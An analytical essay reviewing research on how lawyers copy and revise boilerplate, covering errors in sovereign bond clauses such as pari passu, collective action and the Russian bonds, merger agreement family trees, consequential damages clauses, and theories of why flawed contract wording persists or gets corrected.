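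Comparing only two periods can also hide a rise and fall between them. Nearly half of the offerings in *Variation in Boilerplate* had the mandatory law exception before October 2014, so its share had since fallen by about half, even though it appears to have spread from 12% to 22% when only the two periods are compared.

Buchheit and Gulati (2025), in *Clause and Effect*, examined a random sample of 175 bonds under English law and found the open-ended fiscal laws clause in about a quarter of those from emerging markets. This is close to the 23% found in the earlier count, although Gulati worked on both counts and the samples cover different kinds of bond.

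The researchers' predictions fit the new clauses least well. They expected lawyers to experiment with a new clause, make mistakes, and settle on a sound version fairly quickly. But about seventeen years after collective action clauses entered the New York market, 86% of bonds still had the faulty condition on cancelling an acceleration. Experimentation is also unlikely to explain why 99% of bonds share a weakness in the disclosure duty. It looks more as if lawyers copied a single design that had the weakness from the start.

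### Experts and novices

Scott and colleagues propose that the same contract can contain both clever changes that favour the state and careless mistakes that hurt it because two groups of lawyers write these bonds. A small group of experts, called "gurus", work on restructurings as well as new issues. They know which words matter in a default, so they add wording that helps their state clients and remove wording that hurts them. A larger group of "novices" may be senior in corporate work, but their sovereign bond work has been limited to new issues. They work fast and have never seen the consequences of a bad clause. If the experts gradually grew in number after 1990, wording that favours the state should have spread and slips against it should have declined, as most of them did.

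The idea came from the thirty-one interviews. About a third of the lawyers described such a divided market outright, and another third made remarks consistent with it. One expert had tried to point out an error to a young lawyer on the other side, who was "too petrified to change anything". The expert decided that the warning had met any ethical duty and took no further action.

That story explains how an error survives, but a lawyer who is afraid to change anything will not introduce one. The researchers therefore distinguish nervous juniors from confident seniors who come from corporate work and tinker with language they don't understand. Sometimes drafters have to change the text, because a new bank brings a standard form written for another kind of issuer or because the whole market adopts a new clause that the rest of the document must fit. One lawyer called a London firm's attempt to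 combine English and New York provisions "a dog's breakfast", and said that later deals repeated it.

All thirty-one lawyers belonged to the expert group. The researchers had picked them from lists of senior lawyers involved in four major reform projects, and asked them to explain the landmines "assuming you agree" that these were landmines. Unsurprisingly, the experts blamed mistakes on less experienced colleagues. They were much less willing to accept the other half of the theory, that experts plant wording for their clients. In *Contractual Howlers*, one of them puts inadvertence at "probably 80 per cent" and gives stealth a smaller share.

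The researchers also looked for signs of intent in the recent bonds. A poor state is more likely to default, so it has more to gain from favourable wording. States outside the thirty richest had an average of 3.0 of the eight favourable wordings, compared with 1.6 for the richest thirty. After adjusting for governing law and the prominence of the law firms, the difference was about one wording per bond. But states that hired one of the busiest firms had slightly fewer of these wordings than other states, though that difference could be due to chance. The researchers reply that most of the wording probably entered the contracts in earlier deals, perhaps under different lawyers. They may be right, but the claim that experts put it there still has no direct support.

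Ukraine comes closest to providing some. In four bonds from 2002 to 2014, the trustee had to be satisfied that an amendment would not materially harm the bondholders. In 2018, after Russia's first invasion, Ukraine alone could decide this, and could make amendments that did no material harm "in the opinion of the Issuer". The timing suggests that Ukraine was preparing for trouble. White & Case represented Ukraine before and after the change, while the underwriters had different lawyers.

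The new wording may instead have come with a different bond structure. The earlier clause covered a trust deed, whereas the 2018 clause covers an "Agency Agreement", and a bond with only a paying agent has no trustee whose opinion could count. The same might be true of some other bonds behind the rise from 20% to 67%, since the study does not separate bonds with trustees from those without.

Choi, Gulati and Scott's later book, *Contract Hazards* (2025), is based on more than two hundred interviews. It keeps the two groups but stresses another role for the experts, who devise new ways to exploit flaws in the standard contract. The novices respond with minor additions that fail to stop them.

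### Mexico and Italy rewrite a clause

Mexico's pari passu clause shows how a repair can introduce a slip. Scott and colleagues compared six Mexican offerings at intervals of about five years. The 1995 clause spelled out which other debts the bonds ranked equally with. From 2000 to 2010, the clause used the term "public external indebtedness" and cited a definition in the negative pledge. In response to the Argentine litigation, the February 2015 version added a sentence saying that Mexico need not pay its debts ratably. It also dropped the citation to the definition, although the repair did not require this. The 2020 version was substantially the same as the 2015 one.

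The researchers think this could explain why over-broad pari passu clauses stayed common while the other two errors declined. Lawyers who revise a clause to fix one problem may introduce another, and after the New York rulings they revised this clause across the market. The explanation is reasonable, but one country's example cannot establish it, and some other states narrowed their clauses during the same round of revisions. A better test would compare states that rewrote the clause with states that left it alone.

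The harm to Mexico may also be small. The 2015 clause still uses "public external indebtedness", which doesn't naturally describe a local firefighter's salary, and a court could look for the definition in the negative pledge, if it was still there. The case fits poorly with the idea that novices cause the slips. Cleary Gottlieb represented Mexico and Sullivan & Cromwell represented the underwriters in all six offerings, so both firms had known the contract for twenty years.

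A rewrite removed an error from Italy's bonds. In 2000, any holder could demand early repayment, known as acceleration, unless Italy had already cured the default. This did no particular harm, because every holder could block a restructuring anyway. By January 2005 Italy had adopted a collective action clause, and two-thirds of the holders could cancel an acceleration, but only if the default had been "cured or waived". That condition interfered with the new majority voting rule. The 2010 bond repeated it, but by October 2019 more than half of the holders could "rescind or annul" an acceleration unconditionally.

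The flaw therefore lasted at least five years. The series contains no bond between January 2010 and October 2019, so the correction could have come at any time in almost a decade. Italy used its own treasury lawyer throughout, with Skadden Arps acting for the underwriters, so new lawyers are not the obvious cause. Scott and colleagues suggest that Italy or its lawyers noticed the error or learned from other deals. But the voting threshold also changed between the same two bonds, so Italy may have replaced the whole clause for other reasons and removed the faulty condition without anyone noticing it.

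The researchers also made copying slips. In the table of Italian clauses, they describe the 2010 text as substantially the same as in 2015, a year the table does not include. They also report that 77.8% of seven states kept a negative pledge, but 77.8% of seven is not a whole number. Neither slip affects the main frequencies, but the coding of seventeen wordings in 175 contracts could contain errors too.

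### The Russian bonds

Russia's foreign bonds were trading at or above face value before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Sanctions then made a default likely, which gave creditors a reason to read the contracts. Weidemaier and Gulati (2022), in *Russia's Perplexing Sovereign Bonds*, found that the bonds lacked the usual waiver of immunity and the usual agreement to appear in a foreign court. They expected that courts in London, and perhaps New York, would eventually accept a case, but only after months of delay for creditors.

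Russia had also edited its pari passu clause around 2012 or 2013. The old clause promised that the bonds "shall" rank equally with present and "future" debts. The new one drops both words and describes how the bonds rank "as at their date of issue", which arguably leaves Russia free to lower their rank the next day. But another clause makes it a default if the bonds fail to rank equally for 60 days, which implies a continuing promise. Weidemaier and Gulati could not tell whether such clauses were mistakes, clever drafting or some of each.

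In *Contractual Howlers*, Scott and colleagues describe seven more flaws. Some bonds issued after 2014 allow Russia to pay in rubles if it cannot pay in the promised currencies "for reasons beyond its control". Russia could argue that sanctions are such a reason, while a creditor would reply that Russia brought the sanctions on itself. The bonds that fell due in April 2022 lacked this clause but had a currency indemnity clause. Under it, a payment in another currency counts as the amount of dollars it could buy on the day the holder received it. So Russia might pay rubles into an account in Moscow, convert them to dollars, freeze the dollars under its own capital controls, and claim to have paid.

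Russia could also exploit the voting rules. It is allowed to issue more bonds of an existing series and place them with friendly holders, a risk that Uruguay had addressed in its own bonds years earlier. If holders vote on the payment terms at a meeting, the usual 75% majority applies only to those present. Russia chooses where the meeting is held, and if too few attend, an adjourned meeting often needs holders of only 25% of the bonds, so holders of 18.75% of the series could approve a change.

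Some flaws look accidental. The 2018 bond lists several events of default, including a failure to pay, but attaches consequences only to the last, a breach of the pari passu clause. The researchers found this structure in no other bond and think it was probably a "goof", even though it helps Russia by making it much harder for bondholders to demand early repayment. The error in the pari passu clause could instead hurt Russia. The clause covers almost all the state's obligations, so Russia might breach it by paying soldiers' wages while leaving bondholders unpaid.

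Scott and colleagues count roughly sixteen flaws in the Russian bonds, compared with nine in the average sovereign bond, and put Russia at one end of the range. The comparison is unfair because seven of the sixteen are newly discovered flaws that were not on the list used for other states. On the original list of seventeen, the Russian bonds have nine, which is the average. The extra seven may well be unusual, but a similar search of another state's bonds would probably find extra flaws too.

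An expert told the researchers why Russia's bonds might still be worse. After the sanctions of 2014, Russia could no longer easily hire Western banks and turned to state-owned ones such as VTB. Those banks instructed the underwriters' lawyers, so nobody involved in the drafting was looking out for investors. This explanation fits the ruble clause, which drafters wrote with sanctions in mind, but it cannot explain the pari passu edit, which came before the annexation of Crimea. The researchers say they cannot rule out either deliberate design or error for any of the seven.

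### Did investors know what they were buying?

Investors might have noticed the odd wording and paid less for the bonds, in which case they got what they bargained for. Choi, Gulati and colleagues (2024) were able to test this in *Obscure contract terms* because some of them had happened to discuss two unusual bonds on a podcast and a *Financial Times* blog. If investors already knew about the wording, the publicity should not have moved the prices.

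The World Bank had partly guaranteed a Ghanaian bond due in 2030, which should have protected its holders. But the bond also contained a collective action clause, probably copied unchanged from Ghana's ordinary bonds. The clause allowed Ghana to pool this bond with the others, so 75% of the combined holders could impose a deal that ignored the guarantee. The researchers used the previous 70 trading days to estimate how the guaranteed bond normally moved with Ghana's ordinary ones. In the days around the blog post of 29 November 2022, its daily returns were between 1.1 and 1.6 percentage points lower than expected. A podcast on the same subject two weeks later had little further effect.

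The other bond came from the state-owned SriLankan Airlines, with a guarantee from Sri Lanka, and its wording helped the holders. The bond could not be pooled with the state's bonds, and at $175 million it was small enough for a few investors to block any deal. After a podcast in April 2022, it rose by an estimated average of about eight percentage points a day relative to Sri Lanka's own bonds. That effect is large, but in the main test it is barely significant at the weakest usual level. A blog post in June had no clear effect.

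Both results suggest that prices had not fully reflected the wording, even though both countries were in financial trouble. But two bonds are a very small sample, and Choi and colleagues believe that some traders already knew about the wording. Those traders may have been waiting for others to notice, so the publicity could have moved prices even if those traders learned nothing new from it. Better wording was available to the airline in Sri Lanka's own bonds, which had begun to include pooling in 2018, but the airline's 2019 bond used an outdated template that the researchers had seen only a handful of times.

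## Do ordinary commercial contracts show the same pattern?

When Choi, Scott and Gulati presented their bond research, lawyers and scholars often objected that it would not generalise. These critics argued that politics shapes sovereign debt more than law does, whereas the lawyers who negotiate company takeovers keep their contracts up to date. The three researchers describe the objection in *Revising Boilerplate in Private Equity and Public Company Contracts* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2019). Anyone can check it against real contracts, because companies listed in the United States must file their important ones with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator.

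### Family trees of merger agreements

Anderson and Manns (2016), in *The Inefficient Evolution of Merger Agreements*, collected 12,407 agreements that public companies filed between 1994 and 2014, and tried to find the precedent for each one. They used a computer to compare all of the roughly 77 million pairs, counting how many words a drafter would have to insert or delete to turn one agreement into the other. Even though all the agreements concern the same kind of deal, 99.76% of a sample of pairs were less than 25% similar, so a closer match was probably the result of copying. They therefore treated the earlier agreement that needed the fewest edits as the likely precedent, and linked each agreement to its precedent to build family trees.

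Scholars of medieval manuscripts use similar methods to work out which scribe copied from which. A shared oddity is much stronger evidence of copying than shared correct wording, which is weak evidence because two lawyers with the same problem may solve it the same way. If two contracts both refer to a schedule that neither of them has, one probably came from the other, or both came from the same source. Anderson and Manns measured overall similarity, not individual mistakes, but their method works because idiosyncratic wording survives heavy editing. They also report that lawyers inadvertently leave in details from earlier deals.

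Lawyers mostly chose precedents that were familiar and recent. The buyer's law firm usually writes the first draft, and in 53% of cases it had also represented the buyer in the precedent deal. The median precedent was about 14 months old. Outside banking, only 28% of precedents came from the same industry as the new deal.

The lawyers then revised the precedent heavily, inserting or deleting a median of 21,866 words in documents of about 27,000 words. Anderson and Manns conclude that lawyers routinely rewrite over half the text, and they call much of this "editorial churning". The word count suggests a somewhat smaller share, because replacing a word takes one deletion and one insertion. If both documents are equally long, the drafters replaced about 11,000 words, or 40%. Moving a paragraph without rewriting it would also count its words twice.

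It is harder to show that the changes were unnecessary. The best evidence is that successive agreements by the same buyer were generally more than 70% similar, even though each was for a different company. But a repeat buyer may also do similar deals and insist on its own terms. The count also includes whatever the seller's lawyers won in negotiation, and it cannot separate those concessions from cosmetic edits. Ken Adams, who shares the low opinion of merger drafting, writes in *The Endless Inefficiency of M&A Drafting* (Adams on Contract Drafting) that comparing texts "can't tell you what works best".

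After ten generations, an agreement was barely more similar to its ancestor than to a randomly chosen agreement. At 14 months per generation, that takes about twelve years, whereas Uruguay's deposit condition has kept the same words for twenty. Lawyers who rewrite this much have many chances to remove inherited mistakes and to add new ones, and the trees do not show which happens more often. Because similarity is averaged over the whole document, a clause could also stay unchanged while the text around it is rewritten.

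Some of the changes clearly had a purpose. John Coates, a law professor at Harvard, studied two decades of merger contracts and found that deals with a "top-up option" closed about 18 days sooner. The option helps a buyer reach the shareholding it needs to finish quickly. Buyers may have used it mainly in deals that were going to be quick anyway, but a phrase with no purpose would be unlikely to show such a pattern.

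The family trees give each agreement a single parent, which may be less realistic now than it was in 2014. According to DealLawyers.com Blog's *M&A Agreements* (2025), Melissa Sawyer of the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell describes lawyers who collect the other side's past agreements and use software, now including AI, to "cobble together Frankenstein drafts" from them. In Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Merger Agreements are Too Long* (2025), Sawyer warns that adding so many words can make a draft inconsistent. A clause that worked in its original contract may conflict with the other clauses in the new one.

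### A damages clause, phrase by phrase

When one company buys another, the seller makes statements about the business, such as that its accounts are accurate, and agrees to compensate the buyer if those statements are false. Most such contracts exclude certain kinds of loss from this compensation. Chowdhury, Chudkowski and colleagues (2024) began *Consequential Damages Clauses* with an example that one of them had shown to first-year law students to illustrate how skilled parties improve on the law's default rule. A student called it hard to read, and the professors privately thought it was gibberish.

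Under the default rule, which comes from the 1854 English case *Hadley v. Baxendale*, whoever breaks a contract pays for the losses that naturally follow. Losses from the other party's special circumstances count only if both sides knew of those circumstances when they made the contract. The clause, from a 2012 deal between two gas pipeline businesses, adjusts that rule in layers.

| Wording | Effect |
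|---|---|
| "Notwithstanding anything to the contrary in this agreement" | Overrides any other part of the contract that conflicts with the clause |
| No liability for "punitive or exemplary damages" | Excludes damages meant as punishment. The two words mean the same thing, and courts rarely award such damages for breach of contract |
| Nor for "lost profits or consequential, special or indirect damages" | Excludes lost profits and three categories that courts have trouble defining |
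| Except losses "not based on any special circumstances" that are also the "natural, probable and reasonably foreseeable result" | Restores ordinary losses, including ordinary lost profits |
| "Nothing relating to the new commercial agreements" counts as special circumstances | Lets a party claim foreseeable losses connected with certain other contracts |
| "Regardless of the form of action" | Applies the limits whatever legal theory a party sues on |
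| Except damages in "any action by a third party" | Restores everything excluded, even punitive damages, if the injured party owes it to an outsider |

Suppose the seller wrongly stated that a pipeline had all its permits, and a regulator shuts it for a month. The buyer can claim the profits it would normally have earned, but not those from an unusually lucrative side deal, unless that deal is one of the "new commercial agreements".

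Glenn West, a retired takeover lawyer whose articles inspired the study, defended the clause in a published reply, and the professors now accept that it mostly works. West sees it as the product of sophisticated bargaining. It avoids the worst wordings of older clauses, and the passage on the new commercial agreements fits this particular deal. It is still flawed, because it excludes losses from special circumstances even if both sides knew about them, and it doesn't settle every meaning that courts have given to "consequential". But the professors had mistaken a clumsy attempt to fix older wording for nonsense, and anyone who counts drafting errors in contracts they didn't negotiate risks doing the same.

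For the main study, Chowdhury and colleagues randomly sampled 423 acquisitions involving a private company and 627 other commercial agreements, such as supply and consulting contracts, filed between 2010 and mid-2023. The clause appeared in 90% of the acquisitions and 79% of the other agreements. The researchers took their list of bad wordings from West's articles and counted how many appeared in each clause.

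| Kind of exclusion | Acquisitions, to 2015 | Acquisitions, after 2015 | Other agreements, to 2015 | Other agreements, after 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Deadly": lost profits, diminution in value, multiples of earnings, business interruption | 0.84 | 0.45 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Ambiguous: consequential, indirect, special, incidental | 2.4 | 1.5 | 3.1 | 3.0 |
| Redundant: punitive, exemplary, treble | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.2 |

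Excluding certain kinds of damages from an acquisition contract can prevent the buyer from recovering most of its loss. If a buyer pays ten times a company's annual earnings and the seller has overstated them by $1 million, the buyer has overpaid by $10 million. A clause that excludes damages based on "multiples of earnings" might limit the claim to $1 million.

The acquisition agreements improved after West and other senior lawyers campaigned against these wordings in articles, conferences and mock negotiations. The other agreements, where nobody is known to have campaigned, stayed the same, which makes it plausible that the campaign worked. But the researchers chose 2015 as the dividing line because the lawyers they interviewed had pointed to it, and the effect is less certain under an alternative statistical model. The improvement was also slow. About half of the acquisition agreements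 still had a deadly exclusion in 2023, 15 years after West's first article on the subject.

The researchers also interviewed more than 85 lawyers. Most of the forty-odd non-specialists showed little interest in the clauses, called them standard, and suggested reading West. The thirty or so experts said they always read the clause in their own deals, but nearly all thought other lawyers copied it with little care. Some non-specialists and one litigator suggested that vague wording was useful because it left room to argue later. A judge who was once a deal lawyer called that an after-the-fact justification, since "no one is thinking about these provisions".

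In West's account, a good lawyer wrote the clause to solve a real problem, other lawyers copied it into deals where that problem didn't exist, and still others patched it. Proposing to replace a standard clause slows a deal down, so the parties add exceptions to the old text instead. West found the same mixture of design and copying in 58 agreements from early 2024. Many excluded only punitive damages, which has little effect. A few kept the old list but added exceptions that restored most of what it excluded. West gives no counts and was judging the success of his own campaign, though he also doubts that his 2015 article alone caused the change.

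Not all of these wordings are copied errors in the sense used for bonds. A seller would choose to exclude lost profits, and some experts said that a buyer competing in an auction has to accept the exclusion. The fall from 0.84 to 0.45 may therefore reflect both harder bargaining by buyers and better drafting by lawyers. The ambiguous terms are clearer examples of copied errors, because neither side predictably gains from a word that courts cannot define.

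### The same clause in private and public deals

*Revising Boilerplate* (Choi, Scott and Gulati, 2020) tested whether lawyers revise old wording sooner when their clients have more at stake. It studied the "no recourse" clause, which stops the other party from pursuing a company's owners for the company's obligations. Lawyers began putting the clause in corporate bonds in the late 1800s, before state law reliably gave shareholders that protection. It has since become important to private equity funds, which buy whole companies and could face lawsuits over their deals. In a series of cases, some from the 1990s, courts held that the standard wording blocks only claims for breach of contract, so the owners could still be sued on other grounds, such as fraud.

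The researchers expected private equity contracts to change faster than public companies' bonds, because a fund has few investors with a lot to lose, whereas bondholders are scattered and leave the drafting to others. In a random sample of more than 600 contracts from 2005 to mid-2019, few of the bonds had a revised clause. From 2012 onwards, more than half of the private equity contracts had one, as did nearly all of those from the five leading law firms in that market. About 20 bonds from state-linked issuers, too few for the main analysis, still used the nineteenth-century version word for word.

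This fits the idea that stronger incentives lead to better revision, but the two markets differ in other ways. The new wording was worth more in private equity because it protects the fund that is paying the lawyers. Senior lawyers also urged the change at industry meetings in 2012, and large firms may have found it easier to make the change together. Even the faster market was slow to respond, since some of the rulings were more than a decade old.

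### Choosing a law and a forum

Many commercial contracts specify which state's law applies and whether disputes go to court or to private arbitrators. Coyle and Weidemaier (2017) write in *Interpreting Contracts Without Context* that lawyers often copy these clauses whole and may not realise that several versions exist. Small differences in wording can matter. If a contract is "governed by" New York law and one party sues the other for fraud, it is unclear whether New York law also applies to the fraud claim. A judge would normally ask what the parties intended, but they may never have thought about it. Coyle and Weidemaier call this problem "quite common, perhaps endemic" and suggest that lawyers could offer courts surveys of what people in the market want such a clause to mean.

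Adams on Contract Drafting's *Should Contract Provisions Mean What Most People Think They Mean?* describes how Coyle later gathered that kind of evidence in 86 interviews and e-mail exchanges with lawyers. Some of the rules courts use to read these clauses matched what the lawyers wanted, and others did not. Where they don't match, a standard clause can produce a result most of its users would reject. A lawyer who knew the courts' rule could avoid this by adding a few words.

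Other wording is largely redundant. Many clauses choose a state's law "without regard to conflict-of-laws principles", meaning the rules that might send a case to another state's law. Coyle found that American courts almost always read clauses this way even without the phrase, and Adams recommends omitting it in *Revisiting Governing-Law Provisions*, published on Adams on Contract Drafting.

Lawyers can also copy an omission. Jotwell reports that Julian Nyarko examined hundreds of thousands of contracts filed with the SEC and found that 75% specified a governing law but only 44% specified a court or other forum. In *Stickiness and Incomplete Contracts*, Nyarko (2021) found no sign that lawyers negotiate over forum clauses, or that firms revise their templates in response to changes in the advantages and drawbacks of including one.

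It is easy to explain a pattern after the fact. Kostritsky studied 343 merger agreements, interviewed 15 lawyers and sent a survey to 812, and concluded in *Context Matters* that merger agreements had not moved towards New York law. Scholars had already explained the apparent move by saying that parties preferred New York's more literal reading of contracts.

### A count of drafting errors

These studies each follow a few clauses. Spellbook, a company that sells AI software for reviewing contracts, did a much broader count. Its *Humans Hallucinate Too. 60% of SEC-Filed Contracts Contain Errors* reports that the software reviewed 3,019 contracts filed between 2005 and 2026, about 60,000 pages, and flagged 3,661 issues, roughly one for every 16 pages. Carolino (2026), in *Analysis of over 3,000 contracts finds 60 percent had drafting errors*, reported the results in June, including that 2.5%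 were high-risk.

Only 94 of the issues (2.5%) were high-risk, meaning that they changed the agreement and seriously hurt at least one party by doing so. There were 3.1 high-risk issues per hundred contracts. One loan agreement set its limit at $1.56 million in words and $1.75 million in figures. In another contract, interest on a bond started to accrue on the day the bond matured, thirty years too late.

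Spellbook says it counted only objective mistakes visible in the document, but its definition also includes ambiguities and "clauses that may not work as written", which are matters of judgement. The software found and graded the issues, and the published method mentions no check by lawyers. The company calls its figures a floor because it used a cautious setting and could not see attached documents. The figures are a floor only if the software raised few false alarms, and the professors' misreading of the damages clause shows how easily such errors can arise. Spellbook also has an interest in a high number, since it used the 60% figure to promote a new proofreading product in *Introducing Proofread* (Stevenson, 2026).

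The count is still useful as a rough guide to scale, since its examples are specific and long documents can be expected to contain slips. But it doesn't separate copied mistakes from new ones. In that loan agreement, somebody may have updated the figure and forgotten the words, or mistyped the figure. The rate also stayed close to one issue per contract throughout, at 1.15 in 2005–2009 and 1.29 in 2020–2024. This doesn't support the idea that errors steadily accumulate, although Spellbook had fewer contracts from the early years.

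High-risk issues were most common in heavily negotiated documents. There were 15 per hundred agreements to purchase notes and 12 per hundred agreements to buy shares or assets, compared with 3 per hundred bond indentures. Spellbook attributes the difference to length and custom drafting. But the figures are per contract, so a longer document would have more issues even if its lawyers made no more mistakes per page.

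### How far the bond findings carry over

Lawyers outside sovereign debt also copy wording without much thought, and some of it stays in use for years after specialists have explained what is wrong with it. The damage is probably different, though. Nearly every sovereign bond has a pari passu clause, so one ruling in New York alarmed the whole market. Merger agreements vary so much that a bad phrase may affect fewer deals, but lawyers also learn less about other versions from a ruling on one.

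Negotiation protects some terms better than others. Unlike bond investors, the buyer and seller of a company each have their own lawyers, who concentrate on the terms their clients care about and don't give a governing-law clause the same scrutiny. In the loan market that Buccola and Hoffman studied, for instance, borrowers and lenders fight over how much higher the rate on a borrower's future loans can be, typically a quarter of a percentage point, before the borrower has to raise the rate on its existing loan.

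Lawyers have kept using the term "consequential damages" in commercial contracts, although courts have struggled with it for at least half a century. In 2011 the Delaware judge Leo Strine suggested that one list of damages terms came from lawyers "who themselves were unclear on what those terms mean". A few of the agreements that West read in 2024 still had similar lists. Litigation might have been expected to make the biggest difference, since ordinary commercial disputes reach the courts all the time, while flaws in a state's bonds can stay hidden until the state runs short of money.

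## Why do some copied errors last while others are corrected?

Litigation can expose bad wording, but someone still has to rewrite it. Some economists would expect that to happen without much prompting. In 1979 Clifford Smith and Jerald Warner wrote that "harmful heuristics, like harmful mutations in nature, will die out". Scott and colleagues quote this line as the conventional view of standard contracts. On this view, a borrower with a worse contract pays a higher interest rate or loses deals until it copies a better one.

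The evidence partly supports the idea that people correct errors when the stakes are high. According to Choi, Gulati and Posner, in *The Evolution of Contractual Terms in Sovereign Bonds*, states and creditors responded to defaults by strengthening both the terms that help creditors sue and the terms that help states restructure. If so, errors should be rarest where experts handle the largest sums. But Baird (2017), in *Pari Passu Clauses as Skeuomorphs*, compares a pari passu clause in a trillion-dollar market of professionals to "a clock that strikes thirteen", and observes that the usual excuses for bad terms don't apply there.

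Competition also can't penalize a flaw that buyers don't notice. The prices of the Ghanaian and Sri Lankan bonds apparently did not fully reflect their odd wording until a blog and a podcast discussed it.

A defender of the efficient view could reply that most errors cost too little to be worth fixing. Several of the lawyers whom Scott and colleagues interviewed made a similar argument, saying that states rarely default, that most defaults end in a friendly renegotiation, and that states repay to protect their reputation. Suppose a flaw has one chance in a thousand of costing $100 million. The expected loss is $100,000, and a long negotiation between two large law firms could easily cost more. That is a fair reason not to reopen a clause that both sides would argue about, but a poor one for leaving out a definition that most other bonds already contain.

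### The value of using what everyone else uses

*Standardization and Innovation in Corporate Contracting (or the Economics of Boilerplate)* (Kahan and Klausner, 1997) attributes the persistence of contract terms to two benefits that their users create for each other. Past users have worked out how to draft a term and what it means (a learning externality), and future users will bring more court rulings and more lawyers who know the term (a network externality). Suppose a better clause would be worth $3 million more to each issuer, but an issuer that adopted it alone would lose $5 million worth of these shared benefits. Every issuer would then keep the old clause, even though all would gain by switching together.

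Officials describe their choices in much the same way. *If Boilerplate Could Talk* (2019), based on interviews with more than 100 officials responsible for the bonds of 28 countries, reports that once a term counted as standard, its content often seemed secondary to them. They appeared willing to give up some of the benefits of better terms to avoid sending investors a bad signal and to keep their bonds easy to trade.

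A test came in 2000, when Ecuador restructured bonds whose payment terms could change only with every holder's consent. *The Strategy of Boilerplate* notes that many people already thought this requirement inefficient. Ecuador got around it by asking holders who accepted its offer to vote, as they gave up their old bonds, to change other terms that did not require unanimous consent. Anyone who refused the offer would be left with a less attractive bond. Bondholder groups protested angrily.

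Choi and Gulati (2004), in *Innovation in Boilerplate Contracts*, reason that if the parties had wanted unanimity, they would have closed this loophole in the next bonds. The terms hardly changed for about two years. Then, starting with Mexico in February 2003, the market moved away from unanimity and adopted collective action clauses. The lawyers who handled the most bond issues for states led the change. Choi and Gulati conclude that standardization had helped keep the unanimity rule in place, but they acknowledge that other scholars doubt how much network effects matter.

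Kahan and Klausner's theory is less helpful in explaining why drafting slips last. A cross-default clause that lacks its usual definition already departs from the standard, so the incentive to use shared wording should help to correct it. The theory best explains why clauses stay uniform, whether or not they are good.

### Reasons to wait

The lawyers interviewed for *Variation in Boilerplate* gave more specific reasons for leaving the pari passu clause alone after the New York ruling. One was that a state that changes a standard clause by itself can't know how investors will react. If this uncertainty deters changes, markets whose lawyers already coordinate should correct errors sooner.

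In 2009, according to Choi and colleagues' *Investigating the Contract Production Process*, prominent lawyers in London and New York urged their colleagues to add a few words to the governing-law clause, so that the chosen law would also cover claims such as fraud in the making of the contract. The addition spread quickly through English-law sovereign bonds, in almost identical words, but slowly through New York-law bonds, although the problem had arisen there first. Choi and colleagues credit the London firms' committees and research departments for the faster adoption. But the English lawyers were responding to a European regulation and the Americans to a series of court cases, so the English may simply have had clearer notice.

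After the ruling against Argentina, coordination wasn't enough to get the pari passu clause changed. Debt managers in the euro area meet regularly and discuss contract reform, yet Choi and colleagues found that almost none of their states had changed the clause or the explanations around it by October 2014. The Latin American states that acted sooner share a few New York law firms, but they had also seen holdout creditors use the clause against Peru and Argentina, so they had more reason to worry.

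A state with many bonds outstanding has another reason to hesitate before correcting a clause, because a new clause can cast doubt on the old one and traders dislike having to distinguish between bonds from the same state. This would explain why new issuers used Argentina's wording less often before October 2014. But established issuers also changed their clauses from late 2014, while they still had many old bonds outstanding, so doubt about old debt may delay a correction but doesn't prevent it.

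Some lawyers hoped that a higher court would correct the ruling, which could explain why they left the clause alone. The timing is consistent with this, because the wave of changes began a few months after the Supreme Court declined the case in June 2014. But lawyers also left the clause alone in the years after Peru settled with Elliott in 2000, when no appeal was pending. This explanation applies to few errors, because most never reach a court.

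Choi and colleagues give the most weight to the lack of evidence about what the clause once meant. Lawyers can't easily restore a meaning that nobody knows, and any edit may become a court's best evidence of what the clause means. If they are right, we would expect states to begin by explaining the clause instead of changing it, and several did. The collective action clauses, which lawyers understood, also changed much faster.

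I find this less persuasive as an account of the whole delay.

Lawyers did not need to recover the term's original meaning to fix it. Mexico's lawyers could have written their sentence about ratable payments right after the Brussels order. Before they did, states issued trillions of dollars of bonds with the uncorrected term, as Choi and colleagues note in *The Black Hole Problem in Commercial Boilerplate*.

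### Who would pay for the repair?

The officials who sell a bond want the money now, and the bankers want their fee. Both will probably have moved on before any default. Lawyers told Scott and colleagues that they would happily bill for the hours needed to improve the standard form, but that neither side's clients would allow it.

If errors last because agents are short-sighted, corrections should come sooner when the negotiators will bear the consequences. The no-recourse clause fits this explanation, since private equity funds revised it long before bond issuers did. But indifferent agents would also neglect to add favourable wording, and someone did add wording that lets states decide for themselves what counts as a "manifest error". Indifference also can't explain why three similar errors, in the same bonds and handled by the same lawyers, declined at very different rates.

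Time pressure is a related explanation. States try to sell bonds while market conditions are good, and reusing the last deal's documents is the quickest way to reach agreement. This explains why nobody corrects a clause during a deal. Lawyers could still correct the template between deals, but there may be nobody to pay for that work. Large New York firms generally research sovereign debt terms only when a particular client will pay, according to the London lawyer on whom Choi and colleagues rely for their comparison. Embarrassment may also contribute, since the lawyer who complained of a "dog's breakfast" suspected that later deals repeated it partly because it was "too embarrassing to fess up later".

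Sometimes the parties keep a useless clause because they like what it expresses. Gelpern and Gulati's *Feel-Good Formalism* gives an example from the Brady bonds, which banks received from 1990 in exchange for writing down their loans to developing countries. The state promised never to seek a restructuring. Lee Buchheit called this "the most fatuous thing ever to have been put into an agreement", because a state that cannot pay will ask for relief whatever it has promised. Ecuador defaulted on its Brady bonds about four years after issuing them. Gelpern and Gulati suggest that the bankers were tired and angry after years of renegotiation and wanted to put that on record. A clause like this can survive even though everybody has noticed the problem. This explanation doesn't extend to accidental errors such as a missing definition, which nobody finds comforting.

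### Three conditions for a correction

In most of these explanations, one of three conditions fails. Somebody has to notice the error, that person has to gain from repairing it, and others have to be able to make the same repair. The last condition is easy to meet when the repair returns a contract to wording that others already use.

Errors that hurt the state meet all three conditions once the state's expert reads the contract. The expert notices that a definition is missing, has a reason to fix it because the state is the client, and can copy the definition from other bonds. Over-broad negative pledges and cross-default clauses both became much rarer after the early 1990s, without any famous lawsuit or industry campaign.

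Wording that favours the state is less likely to be corrected, because the lawyers best able to spot it work for the state. Most of the eight wordings of this kind spread, and for five the increase was statistically significant, at least at the weakest level normally used. One expert was "flabbergasted" that so many states had the power to correct a "manifest error" themselves. The expert had assumed that lawyers would grant this power only in one or two carefully negotiated cases.

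The holdovers don't meet the third condition and only partly meet the second. Experts have long known that the pari passu clause is a poor fit for states, but a bond without it would look odd to investors. All 14 states in the early sample that also issued bonds in 2020–22 still had the clause. The needless permission to buy back bonds attracts less attention, and only seven of 11 states kept it.

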